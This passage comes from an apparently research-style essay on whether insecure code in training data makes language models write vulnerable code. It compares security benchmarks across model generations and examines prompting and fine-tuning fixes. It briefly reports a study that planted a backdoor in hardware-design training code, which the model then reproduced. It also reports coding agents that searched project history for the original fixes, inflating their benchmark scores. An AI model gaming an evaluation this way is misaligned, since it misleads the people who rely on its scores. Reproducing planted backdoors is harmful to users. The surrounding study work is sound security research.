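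Fine-tuning worked best overall, but some weaknesses, such as missing input validation and missing limits on how often a user can make a request, were harder to fix than SQL injection. A model can fix a concatenated query by replacing one familiar idiom with another, but to validate input it has to work out what the particular program should accept. Repairs sometimes introduced new weaknesses, often in the validation code that a model had just added.

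Fine-tuning changes the weights, so in principle it could erase an insecure pattern. It could also leave the pattern in place and make the secure alternative more probable, either everywhere or only in prompts that resemble the security training. Any of these changes could raise a benchmark score. The remaining failures are evidence against complete erasure, and the results of Dubiński and colleagues are a reason to take seriously the possibility that the improvement is limited to prompts like those in the security training. A direct test would give the fine-tuned model unfinished code from an old project full of concatenated queries and check whether it writes more of them.

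### How much of the link researchers have measured

Papers on the security of generated code often state as fact that models write insecure code because they trained on it. In *Bridging Generation and Training*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 114 papers on the quality of training data and generated code to see what supports such claims. Only ten of the papers connect vulnerable training examples with insecure output.

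Even these ten provide different kinds of evidence. Jahanshahi and Mockus counted outdated vulnerable files in The Stack v2 but did not test any model's output. Another approach is to prompt Copilot with code from before a known vulnerability, without access to its training data. The review also describes a controlled experiment in which researchers planted a backdoor in hardware-design code and the model reproduced it. That experiment establishes a cause for a deliberate attack, but not for the insecure code that programmers write by accident. He et al. note that few studies isolate one property of the training data by holding everything else constant.

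The review slightly understates the evidence that insecure code in training affects output. It cites the filtering experiment by Improta and colleagues for its result on syntax errors, which fell only from 7.13% to 6.68% when the data was cleaned, but leaves it out of the ten papers on vulnerabilities. Security issues fell much more, and that result is some of the best evidence that ordinary insecure code has an effect. Together with the results of Tran and colleagues, it makes a good case that insecure fine-tuning data causes insecure output, at least as static analysers measure it. The same claim about pretraining is plausible and consistent with the 2,800 security issues that survived filtering, but it rests mostly on inference.

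In another study in the review, training on a hand-checked set of security fixes led to more secure and more correct code than training on an unchecked set about 19 times as large. The larger set had defects that the checking removed, so the study did not test the effect of adding more good data. It does show that a small set of good examples can be more useful than a larger, flawed one.

In the other study, researchers pretrained models with the same architecture, settings and number of tokens, but removed code that failed to compile from one version of the data. The model trained on the cleaned data wrote correct code more often. This study is the closest to the experiment that is missing for security, which would remove insecure code instead and directly test the claim about pretraining.

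## Security tests of successive models

Until someone runs that experiment, the nearest substitute is to give each new generation of models the same programming tasks. If larger corpora dilute insecure patterns, newer models should write those patterns less often, even without prompts for secure code or special training to write it. These tests are hard to interpret mainly because it is hard to check whether a commercial model has had such training.

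### Copilot in 2021

In *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2021), Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues tested GitHub Copilot about two months after its preview release. They wrote 89 short, unfinished programs in Python, C and Verilog, a language for designing hardware. None was vulnerable as written, but an obvious completion could introduce a weakness. They wrote three programs for each applicable entry in that year's list of the 25 most dangerous software weaknesses. The rest varied the prompt for an SQL injection task or asked for hardware designs, which were rarer in Copilot's training data.

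Copilot offered up to 25 completions for each program. The researchers dropped those with serious syntax errors, which left 1,689 programs. They checked these with CodeQL where they could and by hand where they couldn't, and found that about 40% were vulnerable.

The researchers checked each completion only for the weakness that the program made likely, and counted it as vulnerable only if it definitely was, so they may have missed some flaws. But they also chose situations in which mistakes are likely, so 40% is not the rate for everyday programming.

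Later tests of other models have found vulnerabilities in 38% to 45% of tasks. The tasks, languages and scanners differed between tests, so the results don't show whether the rate has changed in five years. Measuring a trend would require running the same test on successive models.

### The same 80 tasks since 2025

Veracode has tested the security of code from successive models since July 2025. It sells code scanners and an AI tool that repairs flaws, so it benefits if people worry about insecure code. Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) describes a test of 80 tasks, five for each combination of four languages (Java, JavaScript, C# and Python) and four weaknesses. The weaknesses are SQL injection, cross-site scripting, weak cryptography and log injection, in which unfiltered user input reaches a program's log and lets an attacker forge entries.

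In each task, the model completes a function from a comment describing what it should do. A secure version and an insecure version would both work, and the prompt doesn't mention security. Veracode's own scanner then checks the code, and the pass rate is the percentage of tasks in which it finds no vulnerability.

The first edition, Veracode's *AI-Generated Code Poses Major Security Risks* (2025), covered more than 100 models and found vulnerabilities in 45% of cases, a pass rate of 55%. The average pass rate was 55% again in spring 2026 and, according to Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026), 56% in July. Since roughly 2023, the share of generated code with correct syntax has risen from about 50% to more than 95%.

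In October, Veracode (2026) announced an average of 62%, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol tied for first at 73%. The table combines these figures with the July and October results by weakness. The July results come from Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026). The October results come from *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy* by the blogger Vonk (2026), who took them from Veracode's announcement.

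| Pass rate | Spring 2026 | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all models | 55% | 56% | 62% |
| Weak cryptography | 86% | 87% | 87.4% |
| SQL injection | 82% | 83% | 83.7% |
| Cross-site scripting | 15% | 15% | 18% |
| Log injection | 13% | 12% | 12.6% |
| Java, all weaknesses | 29% | 30% | 31% |

Pass rates differ far more between weaknesses than between editions. Veracode partly blames the training data, arguing that models are trained on thousands of concatenated database queries and far fewer parameterised ones, and write whichever form was more common. Its results don't fit this explanation well, because models passed at least 82% of the SQL injection tasks. Either parameterised queries are more common in the relevant training data than Veracode supposes, or something after pretraining has made the models more likely to write them.

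The frequency of insecure examples in the training data is a more plausible explanation for log injection. A program that records a failed login usually just writes the username to the log, so a model may have seen few examples that clean it first. If nearly all the relevant examples are insecure, more data with the same mixture won't help. Veracode offers another explanation, that models are bad at following user input through several steps, which they must do to know that it needs cleaning. The scanner may also count secure code as a failure because it doesn't recognise a valid way of cleaning input.

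Java has by far the worst results. The other languages scored between 57% and 62% in the spring. Veracode suspects that models have learned too much from old Java code that predates modern security frameworks. If so, the share of insecure code in context is higher for Java, which someone with access to a training corpus could test by counting.

Veracode reports that model size made almost no difference in July. Models with more than 100 billion parameters averaged 53%, and medium and small ones averaged 51%. This is some evidence against dilution. Small models often train on more tokens per parameter than large ones, as in the Llama 3 family, and in the experiments with planted text, training on more tokens per parameter made models forget more. If insecure patterns faded in the same way, small models should have an advantage, but they may be worse at programming in other ways, which could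 hide that advantage.

Models built for coding scored 51%, no better than general models at 52%. Reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, averaged 56%, compared with 51% for the others.

### How much of the October gain is real

The average rose six points between July and October, the first apparent support for the dilution argument. Much of the rise may come from a change in which models Veracode tested, since it tested 11 in July and 18 in October. As Vonk notes, adding stronger models would raise the average even if no existing model improved.

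The best score has also hardly changed in a year. In October, Veracode called 73% a record and gave the previous high as 68%, scored by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in July. But a year earlier, Veracode (2025) had reported 72% for GPT-5 Mini and 70% for GPT-5 on the same kind of 80-task test. The difference between 72% and 73% is less than one task.

The averages also don't agree with each other. Vonk averaged the October scores of the 18 models and got 62.1%, which matches the headline figure. But the scores for the four weaknesses average only 50.4%, and those for the four languages 52.9%. Every combination of language and weakness has five tasks, so all three averages should be equal if they cover the same models and count every task equally.

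The July results have the same discrepancy. Coding models averaged 51% and general-purpose models 52%, so no mix of the two can average the headline 56%. This may be because the headline figure covers only the newest models, while the breakdowns also include older ones. In that case, the rates by weakness would lag behind and could hide real progress. If those rates also cover only the newest models, the average across the four weaknesses rose by only about one point between July and October, not six.

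The clearest improvement is in cross-site scripting, where the pass rate rose from 15% to 18%. With 20 tasks for each weakness, that is a little more than half a task per model. Vonk points out that the fix is usually a single familiar substitution, such as using `textContent` instead of `innerHTML` to put text on a web page, and that modern frameworks often clean the text automatically. More recent training data would therefore contain the safe version more often.

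If that is the reason, the improvement comes from what the data contains, not how much of it there is. No direct evidence from the training data supports this explanation, and a developer could also have taught the model the substitution in post-training.

### Tests in real projects

Filling in one function is a narrow test. *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports a broader study by Ilya Kabanov of the research organisation The Weather Report. Checkmarx, another company that sells code-security products, initiated and paid for the study, but says The Weather Report kept control of the benchmarks.

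Kabanov gave 200 tasks to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and two Google models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some came from CyberSecEval, which tests short pieces of code, and others from SusVibes, which sets tasks in open-source projects where programmers had once introduced a vulnerability. The models solved 83% to 95% of the tasks, compared with 44% to 61% for an earlier generation. But only 24% to 36% of the answers both worked and avoided the flaw the task was designed to expose.

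Checkmarx instead describes the last figure as the secure share of the working code. That would mean about 20% to 34% of all answers both worked and were secure. Under either description, most of the working code was vulnerable.

The study allows a comparison across model generations because other researchers had run CyberSecEval on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023. Lagonsin reports that security has not kept pace with correctness, but gives no security scores for the older models. The rate of secure code may therefore have stayed flat or risen slowly.

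SusVibes is an academic benchmark of 200 tasks covering 77 types of vulnerability. Songwen Zhao presented results for 12 combinations of models and agent software at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. The agent that solved the most tasks produced code that worked in 57% of tasks, but code that both worked and was secure in only 11.8%, so 79.3% of its working solutions were vulnerable. On average, the 12 combinations produced working, secure code in less than 10% of tasks.

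*Is AI Coding Safe?* by Endor Labs, another security company, extends the benchmark to newer agents. The table gives four results from February and March 2026.

| Agent software and model | Working | Secure |
|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 62.6% | 17.3% |
| Cursor with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.7% | 13.4% |
| Cursor with GPT-5.3 | 48.0% | 12.8% |
| Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.4% | 7.8% |

Claude Opus 4.6 was the best of these four at writing working code but the worst at writing secure code. Kabanov likewise found that the model with the most correct answers in one test ranked last for security. The two abilities therefore do not have to improve together.

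These scores aren't strictly comparable with the conference results. Endor Labs found that newer agents sometimes searched a project's version history for the original fix, which inflated their scores, so it added a check to detect and correct for this. The agent software also affects the result, so a difference between two rows may not come from the model.

Publishing a correction does not ensure that a later model will follow it. The models Kabanov tested reproduced known vulnerabilities even when these had been publicly documented before training. Similarly, in the comparison of buggy and fixed Java code, StarCoder2 often wrote a bug even when its training corpus appeared to contain only the fix.

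### Asking for secure code

Models might fail Veracode's tests simply because the prompts never mention security. *Broken by Default*, from April 2026, examines this possibility with five models. Each wrote code for 50 prompts, first without and then with instructions to follow security best practice and guard against integer overflow.

| Model | Vulnerable, normal prompt | Vulnerable, with security instructions |
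|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68% | 70% |
| GPT-4o | 66% | 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60% | 60% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64% | 62% |
| Mistral Large | 66% | 54% |
| Average | 64.8% | 60.8% |

The instructions reduced the number of vulnerable programs from 162 to 152 out of 250. Authentication and cryptography improved modestly, but memory allocation hardly changed, even though the instructions mentioned overflow.

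The high absolute rates call for some caution. The analyser belongs to a company that the paper's two authors founded. It searches for an input that would cause a fault and can prove that one exists. It did so for 90 of the 162 programs it flagged, and the other 72 matched a suspicious pattern. The overflow check, as the paper describes it, assumes 32-bit arithmetic. Most current computers calculate memory sizes with 64 bits, so some of the reported overflows could not happen on them.

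Other researchers have also found that general advice has a small effect. In Kabanov's study, a request to follow best practice raised the share of secure, working answers by 1 to 8 percentage points on the tasks in real projects. Zhao reports that hints about the relevant type of weakness improved security on SusVibes by about 3 points and reduced the number of working solutions by up to 7.

More specific instructions can improve security much more. In the comparison of fine-tuning and prompting described earlier, reworded prompts eliminated SQL injection. Kabanov raised the share of secure, working answers to between 43% and 49% by making models describe possible threats before they wrote code. Adding a separate security review raised it to between 47% and 56%, but used four to five times as much computing. Telling a model to reason harder did not improve security, and it halved the number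 of working solutions. This conflicts with Veracode's explanation that reasoning works like an internal code review.

Models can often detect flaws in their own code. *Broken by Default* had models review 89 of their own programs with proven flaws, and they identified 70 (78.7%) as vulnerable. The test included no secure programs, so it didn't measure how often the models would wrongly flag secure code. Lagonsin describes cases in which a model named the exact defence in its planning notes but then left it out of the code.

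So a model can learn the secure pattern and still not use it. This weakens the idea that insecure output comes from too few secure examples in pretraining, at least for flaws that a model can recognise.

### What flat scores and better scores can tell us

The theory predicts flat scores if newer corpora contain more of the same mixture, because the share of insecure code in a given context stays the same. The log injection results fit this prediction especially well. But dilution could still be happening in pretraining if something else cancels it out.

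One possible explanation is reinforcement learning that rewards working code. Veracode argues that developers optimise for correctness, and that ordinary tests often cannot distinguish secure code from insecure code. A concatenated query and a parameterised one both return the right customer, so a test that checks only the result rewards them equally. Training on such tests would leave the model's preference between the two roughly as it was after pretraining. But where the secure version needs an extra check, that check is one more way for the code to fail a test, so the reward could favour leaving it out. Nobody can measure these effects from the finished model's scores alone.

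The lack of a security instruction is a weaker explanation, since general security instructions have helped little. It may still explain some failures, because specific instructions worked better and Veracode's test measures only what models do by default.

Better scores are just as ambiguous. Training on 2,500 security tasks reduced the insecure share of Qwen's output on one benchmark by 13 percentage points, more than twice the October gain in Veracode's average. Developers of commercial models could get a similar improvement from post-training without changing the pretraining corpus. Veracode found the largest improvements in OpenAI's reasoning models, with pass rates of 70% to 72% for GPT-5 models that used extended reasoning. It described GPT-5.1 and 5.2 as no better than the older GPT-4.1, within the margin of error. This pattern suggests that the gains come from reasoning or post-training,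 and offers little support for a steady effect of corpus size.

Newer models within a family also do not always write more secure code. In its main test, with 500 prompts, *Broken by Default* found vulnerabilities in 62.4% of GPT-4o's programs and 54.0% of GPT-4.1's. In the Llama family, the rate was 58.4% for Llama 3.3 70B and 60.6% for the newer Llama 4 Scout. Neither comparison is good evidence for or against dilution, because the models in each pair differ in too many ways besides their training data.

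To use these results as a test of dilution, a researcher would need to know how much code each model trained on, how much of it was relevant to the task, how often that code appeared in training and what the developer had filtered out. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish their training corpora, so it is hard to verify even that each new model trained on more code than the last. The researcher would also need to test models before post-training, but Veracode's leaderboard mostly compares finished products.

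The results count against the practical version of the dilution argument, which is that users can wait for larger corpora to solve the problem. The pass rate for log injection stayed at 12% to 13% between spring and October 2026, whatever companies changed in that time. The results can't rule out a small benefit from dilution that other changes have hidden.

### AI-written code in the next corpus

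New models will increasingly train on code that older models wrote. Veracode says AI writes roughly half of the code committed in organisations that have adopted AI coding tools. Its press release omits that qualification, which makes the figure sound like an estimate for all code. Much company code is also private and will never appear in a public crawl.

Whether this raises or lowers the insecure share depends on how the AI-written code compares with the human code around it. If AI writes a fraction a of the new code for some task, and the insecure rates are m for models and h for people, then

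insecure share of the new code = a × m + (1 − a) × h

AI-written code therefore lowers the share if m is smaller than h and raises it if m is larger. In the July test, m was 17% for SQL injection, 85% for cross-site scripting and 88% for log injection. If those rates held in practice, AI-written database code would lower the share wherever people concatenate more than 17% of their queries. AI-written logging code would raise it unless people failed to clean their input at least 88% of the time.

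Veracode did not give the same tasks to human programmers, so its results provide m but not h. Asare and colleagues' Copilot study can't provide h either, because it included only cases where humans had made mistakes. Veracode's tasks were also designed to offer an insecure option, so m may be different in ordinary work.

People and scanners may reject or repair some of a model's code before it enters a corpus. In Kabanov's study, the same models produced secure, working code in 24% to 36% of cases by default and in 47% to 56% when they planned for threats and reviewed their work. Two organisations could therefore use the same model and add different mixtures of secure and insecure code to the next crawl.
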